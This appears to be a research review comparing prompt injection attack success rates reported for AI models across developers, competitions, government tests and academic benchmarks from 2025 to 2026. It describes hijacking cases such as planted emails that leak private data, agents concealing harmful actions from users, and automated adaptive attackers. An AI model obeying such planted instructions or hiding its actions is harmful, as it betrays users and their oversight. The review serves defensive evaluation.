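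Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 are too close to rank on this surface. Their rates correspond to about 45, 25 and 36 successes in 8,000 attempts, spread over 13, 7 and 8 scenarios respectively. Anthropic also treats the three rates as falling within a narrow band. The rates apply only to this attacker. In September, a version of Shade that Gray Swan had trained for longer succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios.

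### Computer use

The computer-use rates look more like steady progress. In February 2026, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6. In the July card, 7.14% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.54% against Opus 5.

The drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is plausible, but unlike the drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, it isn't a measured result. The February rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, which matches 11 breached scenarios out of 14, and the July test also had 14 scenarios with 200 attempts in each. If the February test had 14 scenarios, the number breached fell from 11 to 7 to 1 across the three models. But the scenarios themselves may have differed, and the attacker may have too, since Gray Swan has upgraded Shade before.

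*Prompt Injection Robustness* provides a better comparison for Opus 4.6, listing attack success rates of 17.8% for that model and 0.43% for Mythos Preview on the same test. The first rate is about 40 times the second, the widest gap in the table. The source is secondhand and gives two conflicting single-attempt rates for Mythos Preview on another benchmark (0.1% and 0.6%). However, its 17.8% for Opus 4.6 matches the figure VentureBeat took from that model's own card, which is some reassurance about the computer-use numbers.

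Mythos Preview also appears to be an exception to the pattern of rates falling with each release. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. In the July card, Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in both areas. If the June statement refers to the same kind of tests, Mythos Preview was the most resistant of the three, even though it was the oldest. Users who switched from it to either newer model would then have gained some capability but lost some resistance to prompt injection.

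The computer-use test has only 14 scenarios, so it can establish little beyond large differences between models. Shade breached seven scenarios against Opus 4.8 and one against Opus 5. If the two models were equally resistant, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so there is good reason to think Opus 5 is more resistant. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because one breach in 14 scenarios is compatible with a true breach rate anywhere from below 1% to about a third. The scenarios also aren't a random sample of real computer work, so the uncertainty about real use is even greater.

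The attacker's method makes this test more convincing than the coding test in one respect. Anthropic describes Shade as optimized directly against the computer-use test cases, while the coding test used attacks transferred from older models, which can make its rates look too low.

### Fable 5.1 and the newest releases

Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on every test that Anthropic reported for both in September 2026. How much of the improvement came from the model itself depends on how often Opus 4.8 answered in its place.

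In coding, Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to Fable 5. The published coding rates of 9.26% and 9.70% are therefore almost entirely results for Opus 4.8, so the table omits them. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. That is encouraging, but a true success rate as high as 0.8% could still plausibly produce 369 failures in a row.

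Fallback matters less in computer use, where it affected 10% of Fable 5.1's requests. Out of 2,800 attempts, about 70 succeeded against Fable 5 and two against Fable 5.1. One of those two went through Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in six scenarios against Fable 5 and in two against Fable 5.1.

In the browser test, 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded against Fable 5.1, but Anthropic traced 21 of those successes to a fallback model. Excluding the roughly 16% of attempts that involved fallback leaves eight successes in about 920 attempts, so Fable 5.1's own rate was about 0.9%. Anthropic gives no such breakdown for Fable 5's browser rate of 6.04%, so the improvement in the underlying model could be larger or smaller than the drop in the published rates.

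In these tests, the safeguards against misuse made Fable 5.1 easier to hijack in coding and in the browser, because they passed work to an older, less resistant model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The September version of the IPI benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, up from 28 and 1,130 in July. The attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Nearly all the remaining successes were in computer use, where the rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use, the category for agents that call other software without operating a screen.

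Fallback made almost no difference here. Attacks succeeded once in 1,653 runs (0.06%) against the fallback model and four times in 5,471 (0.07%) against Fable 5.1 itself. In the coding test against Shade, the success rate for requests that the fallback model served was 9.77%, about 160 times as high. Opus 4.8 was the fallback model for coding in both tests, so the gap comes almost entirely from the attacks and the scenarios. The test with the lower rate used a fixed set of attacks collected from earlier competitions, while Shade is an attacker trained on the test scenarios.

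Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and reports that it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its system card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) simply calls the model more resistant than Opus 5. The card's wording is more careful, since Opus 5 had left little room for improvement on some tests. Resistance to prompt injection is also different from refusing a user's harmful requests, and in coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared.

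The September rates in the table are no longer Anthropic's latest. Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, resists hidden commands much better than its predecessor, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). On November 9, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the newest models, which are again one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Their system card has a section on prompt injection, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card, covers that section.

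### A smaller model ahead of larger ones

The order of the models changes from test to test in the July rows, so resistance does not simply improve with each release or with size. Sonnet 5 has the lowest rate in coding and in the browser. In computer use its rate is the third-lowest of four, about four times that of Opus 5. On the IPI benchmark it has the highest rate, slightly above Opus 4.8.

In the browser test, attackers succeeded in about 12 of 1,290 attempts against Sonnet 5, compared with about 48 against Opus 5 and 383 against Mythos 5. Sonnet 5 is a mid-sized model that Anthropic describes as less capable than its Opus and Mythos models. Opus 5 is larger than Sonnet 5 and came out more than three weeks later, but it was easier to hijack. Sonnet 5 also had a lower attack success rate than Opus 5 when Anthropic ran the modified browser test in September.

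Some early agents had low rates partly because they lacked the skill to carry out attacks. This seems unlikely to explain Sonnet 5's low rate. Sonnet 5 is far more capable than the agents of 2024, and in computer use, where carrying out an attack takes at least as much skill, attackers succeeded against it more often than against Opus 5 or Mythos 5. The table isn't enough to rule the explanation out, though, because the checker in the browser test records whether the injection succeeded, and Anthropic reports no separate count of attacks that a model started to follow but failed to complete.

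Capability can't explain the other models' results either. Opus 5 is substantially more capable than Opus 4.8, and it was harder to hijack on every surface. Mythos 5 is also more capable than Opus 4.8. It was about as resistant as Opus 5 in coding but almost as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 in the browser.

Differences in training are a more plausible cause. Anthropic trains its models against injections in simulated environments, and a model can learn to resist injections in one kind of content without learning to resist them in another. Screenshots of web pages and output from a code terminal are very different inputs. The type of attack may also matter. The coding test used an automated attacker trained on older models, and the browser test used attacks from people, so a model could be vulnerable to one type and not the other. Anthropic doesn't explain the pattern in the July card, and the published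 rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

An accurate report of a model's resistance to prompt injection can still mislead. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that the model had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. In the browser test a month later, in July, professional red-teamers succeeded in almost 30% of attempts against the same model without safeguards. A company that chose Mythos 5 for a browser agent because of its benchmark result, and ran it without Anthropic's safeguards, would have picked one of the two most vulnerable models in the browser test.

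### Thinking helps in coding and may hurt in the browser

Opus 4.8 shows that the same setting can move the rate in opposite directions. Anthropic tested it both with and without thinking on three surfaces:

| Surface | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% of attempts, 23 of 40 scenarios | 17.44% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | 7.14% of attempts, 7 of 14 scenarios | 6.21% of attempts, 9 of 14 scenarios |
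| Browser | 31.5% of attempts, 81 of 129 scenarios | 17.8% of attempts, 60 of 129 scenarios |

In coding, thinking cut the rate by more than half and reduced the number of breached scenarios by 15. In the browser, the rate with thinking was nearly twice as high. Thinking had no clear effect in computer use, where it slightly raised the share of successful attack attempts but lowered the number of breached scenarios.

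Thinking had modestly helped older models resist attacks in computer use. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, it lowered the single-attempt rate from 20.0% to 17.8% for Opus 4.6 and from 14.4% to 12.0% for Sonnet 4.6. For Mythos Preview, the rates were 0.43% with thinking and 0.39% without, too close to show whether thinking made a difference.

The July card has similar pairs for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but the ones for coding and computer use can't be used to settle the question. Gray Swan later discovered that its runs labeled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used thinking. The error doesn't affect Opus 4.8 because it belongs to the previous generation.

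The browser comparison is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic ran that test in Claude Cowork and wrote in September that thinking cannot be turned off there. The product may have changed between July and September. If it didn't, it is unclear what the July runs "without thinking" did differently, although the gap of 81 scenarios to 60 suggests that some setting mattered.

If the browser effect is real, it may be partly due to how the attacks were developed. Red-teamers who developed their attacks against an earlier Opus model with thinking on would have kept the ones that worked despite its reasoning, and those might work less well on a model that acts without thinking first. In coding, longer reasoning may give the model more opportunity to notice that an instruction didn't come from the user. Both explanations are guesses, and testing them would require a browser test in which attackers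 adapt separately to the model with thinking on and with thinking off.

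## What OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have published

Of these four developers, OpenAI has published the longest series of results, but it mostly reports a robustness score, the share of attacks the model resisted. A score of 0.910 means 9% of attacks succeeded. The score can mislead because a small rise near 1 can mean a large proportional drop in successful attacks. A rise from 0.990 to 0.998 cuts successful attacks by four-fifths, while a rise from 0.423 to 0.568 cuts them by only a quarter.

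### OpenAI's agents and the Atlas browser

OpenAI followed Operator with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and with Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, that October. In a December 2025 post about Atlas, the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The post described an attack found by OpenAI's automated attacker, in which a planted email got the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist such attacks, but the post gave no attack success rate for Atlas before or after that training.

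The scores in OpenAI's 2026 system cards are for models, so none of them is a rate for Atlas as a product.

### Five generations on two tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results for five generations of models in a single table. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions. Sol is the flagship, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest.

Both tests in the table plant instructions in the text that an agent's tools return. The first uses known attacks on connectors, the links between ChatGPT and a user's other accounts, such as email. The second uses stronger attacks in much the same format, aimed at web search and at function-calling, in which the model operates outside software. Here are the scores converted into attack success rates:

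| Model | Connectors | Search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 35.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 2.9% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.1% | 10.3% |

Nearly all the improvement on connectors came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released a month apart in late 2025. The rate fell by more than 90% on that test, but by only a quarter against the stronger attacks. GPT-5.2 may have learned to recognize the known attacks without becoming much better at resisting others. However, the two tests also cover different tools, which may explain part of the gap.

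The second column is better evidence of progress. The rate fell by a factor of more than six from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and every generation with a published score did better than the one before. Unfortunately, the column has no score for GPT-5.5. Results on the connectors test had no room left to improve by then, so only the harder test could have shown whether GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4.

We can draw only limited conclusions from even the better column. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attacks, so we can't tell whether the gap between Terra and Sol is more than chance. OpenAI says in the card that its jailbreak test ran without the full set of production safeguards, but doesn't say whether this is also true for prompt injection. Both tests also use fixed attack sets, not an adaptive attacker.

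### Scores that moved after publication

OpenAI also sells "Instant" models, which answer with little or no reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports that attacks on connectors succeeded 43.9% of the time against GPT-5.1 Instant and 0.8% against GPT-5.2 Instant. The rate stayed at about 1% for the next two Instant models. The sudden drop after GPT-5.1 appears in both lines of models.

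Three months later, OpenAI published higher scores for two of those models. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its document on the August updates to ChatGPT, lists GPT-5.3 Instant at 0.998, up from 0.990, and GPT-5.5 Instant at 1.000, up from 0.992. Their attack success rates fell from 1.0% to 0.2% and from 0.8% to zero, respectively. OpenAI warns in both documents that it tests the latest versions of older models, which may explain the change. Whatever the cause, comparing GPT-5.3 Instant's May score with its successor's August score would show an improvement that partly reflects the retesting.

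The August table also covers less than the July table. It has a row for connectors but none for search and function-calling, the test on which Sol had done worse. OpenAI concludes that both Sol and Luna perform on par with earlier Instant models, although the table has no column for Luna.

### How OpenAI replaced its tests

The names of the tests have changed too. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, has a section on prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that the tests for that model included Agent JSK and PlugInject. Neither name appears in the July 2026 table. They may be earlier versions of tests in that table, but a reader can't safely treat the scores as one series on that assumption.

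VentureBeat also criticized the GPT-5.2 card for not separating attack success rates by surface or showing how they change over repeated attempts. It noted that OpenAI had described more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers for the original GPT-5. Those figures measure effort rather than how often attacks succeeded.

In September 2026, OpenAI retired both tests from the July table, saying in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that recent models had saturated them (scored so high that the tests could no longer tell models apart). This is clearly true of connectors, but not of search and function-calling in the last results OpenAI published, where between 5% and 10% of attacks still succeeded. GPT-6 Astra may well have saturated that test, but OpenAI didn't publish its score.

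OpenAI had made a broader version of this argument before. *GPT-Red* (2026), posted on July 15, six days after the card that reported 0.910 for Sol, described commonly used robustness tests as already saturated by the company's latest models.

Replacing a test that every model passes is reasonable, but it ended OpenAI's only series covering more than two generations just before the company's largest reported improvement. Reporting Astra's results on the old tests as well would have connected those tests to the new ones.

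### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

The main replacement is a test against GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. OpenAI first added the test to the GPT-5.6 card in August and reports the results as a rate per attempt.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks in the August tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna, the smallest of the three, had the lowest rate on these attacks but the highest on search and function-calling. Direct attacks succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time, so reporting that figure alone would make Sol look about 75 times as resistant to indirect attacks as it was.

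OpenAI also published results from Gray Swan's IPI benchmark, and a further test, listed under alignment, in which an agent came across planted instructions on a message board. Together with the two retired tests, they give five figures for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | What the rate counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Known attacks | 0.0% | Not reported |
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Single attempts | 3.77% | 0.21% |
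| Search and function-calling | Known, stronger attacks | 9.0% | Not reported |
| IPI benchmark | Success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Message board | Runs in which the agent followed the instructions | 52% | 0% |

In the message-board test, OpenAI gave the agent a browsing task with no internet connection, only a simulated message board stored in the browser. The posts encouraged the agent to disclose private information, promise favors or approve improper access. This closely resembles indirect prompt injection, and the model with a perfect score on connectors followed the instructions about half the time. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to draw out this behavior, so the 52% figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. It does show that a model with a perfect score on known attacks can still fail often in an unfamiliar setting.

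Astra did better in all three tests with results for both models, so the improvement is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the test. The attack success rate fell 18-fold against GPT-Red but only about threefold on the IPI benchmark.

The 15 attempts explain little of that difference. If every attempt had the same chance of success, rates of 27.0% and 8.5% within 15 attempts would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, which is still only a 3.5-fold drop. A more likely reason is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red and then tests them with it. For its fixed jailbreak tests of Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. The card describes no such separation for prompt injection, so Astra's 0.21% may be partly due to its training against GPT-Red.

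The IPI benchmark avoids that problem because its 1,810 attacks come from Gray Swan's public competitions in early 2026. However, OpenAI describes the tested version of Astra as "safeguards-enabled" and doesn't specify whether Sol had the same protection. Some of the drop from 27.0% to 8.5% could therefore come from safeguards rather than the model.

OpenAI already reports how jailbreak success rates change as the attacker gets more attempts, and it could do the same for its GPT-Red prompt injection test. For that test it publishes only the average success rate per query, 0.21%, which doesn't show whether the successes were spread evenly across scenarios or came from a few vulnerable ones.

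### OpenAI's later releases

Astra's figures don't apply to other GPT-6 models. In October, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two models below Astra. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones.

If the indirect score comes from the same GPT-Red test, attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded 2.87% of the time, nearly 14 times Astra's rate and only about a quarter below GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of the gap with Astra may be due to the reasoning setting, since OpenAI tested its ChatGPT models at their lowest level of reasoning in August and may have done so again. Still, a company that read about Astra's robustness and then deployed GPT-6 Sol to save money could get a model not much more resistant than the previous generation.

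OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, followed on October 26 and has a section on prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17 and covers new versions of Astra and Sol. OpenAI's main findings for GPT-6.2 include a decline in jailbreak resistance, and the company responded by adjusting when both models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the main findings one by one in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

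This decline is a reason not to assume that every kind of robustness improves with each release, or that the new Astra matches the old one's 0.21%. It doesn't show that a malicious web page is more likely to hijack GPT-6.2, because jailbreaks come from the user.

### Google

Google's most detailed disclosure is a paper from May 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, by Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In its test scenario, Gemini handles a user's email and can access private information, such as a passport number. The attacker writes one of the emails and succeeds if Gemini sends the information to an outside address.

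The researchers used several automated adaptive attackers. One uses a language model to propose injections, then refines them based on how likely Gemini is to comply. Another starts with a plain request, adds random text and keeps whatever makes Gemini more likely to comply. A third uses a second model to judge which attempts look promising, and it needs only Gemini's visible responses. The first two use probabilities that outsiders normally can't see, so a real attacker would probably lack that advantage.

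Defenses that had looked effective against fixed attacks often failed once attackers adapted to them. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks, a method called adversarial training. This made it more resistant than Gemini 2.0 overall, but attackers still often succeeded. Shi and colleagues also warned that a more capable model isn't automatically more secure.

Google runs these attackers continuously against successive versions of Gemini, so it should have the series of results that readers would need to judge its progress, but it has published much less. VentureBeat reports that, in the Gemini 3 model card, Google calls the model its most secure yet and gives improvements relative to earlier models, but no absolute attack success rates. A relative figure is hard to use without a starting point, since halving a rate could mean going from 60% to 30% or from 2% to 1%.

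The criticism of that card does not apply to everything Google has published. The 2025 paper gives absolute rates for each attacker, including some that reflect badly on Google's models.

### xAI and Meta

xAI took a simpler approach and used a public test. Its 2025 model cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 both report attack success rates on AgentDojo, and the rates are no more than a few percent. Repeating a public benchmark makes the results easier to check than those of a private test. However, as CAISI's retest of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed, a low rate against AgentDojo's old attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

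Meta's researchers built the browser benchmark WASP, but the results described earlier are for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In October 2025, Meta published a rule for agent developers. An agent that works without human approval should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted content, it can access private data, or it can change things and communicate with the outside world. Following the rule limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, whatever model it runs on, but doesn't give buyers a success rate for comparing models.

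### Coverage and continuity

OpenAI's connectors test covers five model generations released over about eight months, the longest series from any of these four developers, but the attack success rate was already below 3% for most of that series.

| Developer and test | Surface | Measure | Longest run on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, connectors | Connected accounts | Robustness score | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6, then retired |
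| OpenAI, search and function-calling | Search and tool use | Robustness score | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6, without GPT-5.5, then retired |
| OpenAI, GPT-Red | Tool use | Share of attempts resisted | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, IPI benchmark | Coding, tool use and computer use | Attack success within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
| Google, automated attackers | Tool use with email | Attack success rate for each attacker | Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 |
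| xAI, AgentDojo | Simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tools | Attack success rate | Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, if the version of the test was the same |
| Meta, WASP | Browser | Attacks started and attacks completed | One round, on other developers' models |

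## What independent competitions and government tests found

Most evidence from outside the developers comes from two public competitions run by Gray Swan, tests by the US government institute CAISI, and academic studies. It also shows that success rates have fallen, mostly since mid-2025, but the fall is smaller and less regular than developers report.

### The Agent Red Teaming competition

For a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, competitors had to plant an event listing that would make a calendar assistant delete all of its user's events for the year. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, including repeated successes against every model.

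The paper reports success rates of 5.7% for the competition's direct attacks, 27.1% for its indirect attacks and 12.7% overall. The overall rate can't be a share of all 1.8 million attempts. It may be a share of the attempts that participants submitted for judging, because successes in a later Gray Swan competition made up a similar 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all attempts. Whichever denominator the paper used, indirect attacks worked almost five times as often as direct ones, so a model's combined rate depends heavily on the mix of attacks it received.

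Some of the successes weren't genuine. Participants earned prizes by satisfying automated judges, and a few exploited gaps in the rules. In one scenario, participants had to make the agent produce French, which its instructions prohibited, and one passed by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute reviewed appeals, but participants had no reason to appeal when an attack was wrongly counted as a success.

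Gray Swan then filtered the attacks with a stricter judge, kept 4,700 of them as a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most did so in close to 100% with ten. These rates are high partly because every attack in the set had already worked against some model. But the attacks also worked well against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

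The paper found little or no correlation between a model's release date and its attack success rate, so as of spring 2025, newer models were not reliably harder to attack.

### A competition for indirect attacks only

A later Gray Swan competition allowed only indirect attacks. According to Dziemian and colleagues, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The published rates exclude four pilot scenarios. Gray Swan asked developers to switch off their filters, so the rates describe the models alone.

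In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent email, and the participant writes one of the messages in the inbox. That message has to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger, while real attackers usually know much less.

The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants breached Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace against every model, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

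In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user, which lowered these rates substantially. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment requirement in about 53% of those cases, which gives its 8.5% success rate. Opus 4.5 met the requirement in only 23.7% of such cases, so its 0.5% success rate implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Without the requirement, the gap between the two models would shrink from 17-fold to about 8-fold.

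When an agent tells the user what it has done, the user can react, but this helps much less if the agent has already sent a password to an attacker than if it has only marked an email as read.

The two competitions had nearly the same overall success rate per attempt, 3.4% and 3.2%. This doesn't show that progress stalled, because the competitions differed. The earlier one included direct attacks, which were less effective, while the later one required concealment, and no model named in the results appeared in both.

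### How Gray Swan built the IPI benchmark

The original version of the IPI benchmark came from the competition for indirect attacks. Gray Swan took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which produced 2,679 attacks across 41 scenarios. It keeps nearly all of them private and tests models on request. It published only 95, all of which had worked against Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3 VL 235B but against none of the closed models. (The versions that developers cite in their 2026 system cards contain different numbers of attacks.)

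Participants found fewer successful attacks against the most resistant models, so the benchmark contains fewer attacks on those models. It includes 344 that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 against Opus 4.5.

This imbalance matters because attacks transferred well from resistant models to vulnerable ones but rarely in the other direction. When Gray Swan ran every attack on every model, the 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. The attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training exploits a weakness many models share, while simpler tricks are enough for the more vulnerable models.

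A resistant model can therefore score well partly because few of the benchmark's attacks are strong enough to work on it. About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the set, succeeded against Opus 4.5. At least 22 of them were probably among the 44 that had originally succeeded against it, since attacks on Claude models worked again at least half the time when Gray Swan reran them. Those 44 attacks, less than 2% of the benchmark, thus probably produced about a third of the model's failures. A set with more attacks of that quality would give the same model a much higher attack success rate.

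### Government tests of Chinese models

After its January 2025 retest of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login credentials. CAISI ran downloaded copies of the models, according to TechRepublic, so the results don't reflect any filters in DeepSeek's own service.

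The test included three DeepSeek models: the original R1 (January 2025), R1-0528 (May) and V3.1 (August). R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, so DeepSeek's models became harder to hijack and then easier again within about seven months.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported a better result for another Chinese open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. CAISI used a private test called HijackEval, in which an agent works with simulated email, calendar entries and documents. CAISI selected the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each combination of model, attacker goal and content type, then tried it on new cases, where none of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

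CAISI also used an automated attacker that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Part of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models may come from safeguards, because CAISI left them on for the American models and added none to the open-weight ones. This test covered only one attacker goal, and CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

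Academic work on Chinese models also shows why a good result against known attacks isn't enough. *RAISED* (2026) describes one open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, as already having low success rates on AgentDojo and a related benchmark without any added defense. But *IterInject* (2026) used an attacker that repeatedly revised its text, and it got much higher rates from four similar models than its starting attacks had:

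| Model | Starting attacks | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 1 of 248 cases | 86 of 248 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5 of 248 | 150 of 248 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 of 248 | 162 of 248 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8 of 248 | 237 of 248 |

All four models would have looked safe if tested only with the starting attacks, which had success rates between 0.4% and 3.2%. The revised attacks had success rates between 35% and 96%.

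### Old and new models in one test

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models, some several generations apart, through the same test. Each model worked as a coding agent on up to 40 tasks, such as debugging or deploying software, and could issue one terminal command at a time. The researchers planted instructions in places such as files, file names and terminal output. The 56 attacks had goals such as leaking a private key or creating an administrator account.

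For each run, a language model judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions, and fixed checks looked for concrete evidence, such as a changed file or a connection to the attacker's server. The average success rate was 19.6% according to the judge and 15.4% according to the checks. Neither measure is definitive. The judge agreed only moderately with human reviewers and tended to miss successful attacks.

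GPT-5 had one of the higher rates, at 26.3%. It often carried out the planted instructions as if they were a normal step in the job, then did what the user had asked. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of runs with an attack, so a user would often have had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

These rates apply to a very simple agent program. *INFUSE* also repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and only 102 worked again. Some of that drop is probably chance, since the attacks were chosen because they had succeeded once, and any of them could fail the next time. Still, the drop is a reason not to treat *INFUSE*'s rates as those of finished products.

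A smaller comparison also points to progress between older and newer models from different developers. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks hidden in documents used for compliance work and found average success rates of 55.8% for GPT-4o, from 2024, and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 2026. Because the models come from different companies, the gap doesn't measure either company's progress. Four types of attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 at most 5% of the time, so at least one other type must have succeeded far more often to bring the average to 10.7%.

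### Which way the rates moved

Where the outside tests allow, the table pairs each older model with a newer one from the same family. The *INFUSE* rates come from the language model judge. Only rates in the same row are comparable.

| Older and newer model | Test | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newer model released by mid-2025** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini | INFUSE | 16.8% | 33.8% |
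| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | One reusable attack, share of scenarios | 58% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Agent Red Teaming competition | 1.85% | 1.61% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | Agent Red Teaming competition | 2.41% | 2.58% |
| o1, o3 | Agent Red Teaming competition | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 | CAISI | Higher | Lower |
| **Newer model released later** | | | |
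| GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 Nano | INFUSE | 33.8% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, V3.1 | CAISI | Lower | Higher |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 | INFUSE | 18.5% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Original IPI attacks | 45% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | INFUSE | 23.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.4 | INFUSE | 26.3% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | INFUSE | 17.6% | 41.9% |

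The competition rates come from Gray Swan (2025) and combine direct and indirect attacks. Gray Swan added o3 near the end of the competition, so o3's rate is based on about 14,000 attempts, compared with 81,000 for o1.

Among the model pairs up to mid-2025, no measured fall in the attack success rate exceeds 14%, and GPT-4o mini was twice as easy to hijack as GPT-3.5 Turbo. That rise may reflect GPT-4o mini's greater skill more than weaker resistance, because GPT-3.5 Turbo could complete only 17.5% of the tasks even without an attack. The success rate fell in five of the seven later pairs, and by more than half in four of those five. This timing fits Anthropic's own results, in which Claude 4 did no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in May 2025 and the large improvements came afterwards.

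The direction of these drops is more certain than their size. Under *INFUSE*'s fixed checks, the rate fell only from 25.8% for GPT-5 to 19.6% for GPT-5.4, and from 9.8% for Claude 3 Haiku to 8.6% for Haiku 4.5. The slight drop for Gemini 3 Flash is based on only 94 runs of the newer model.

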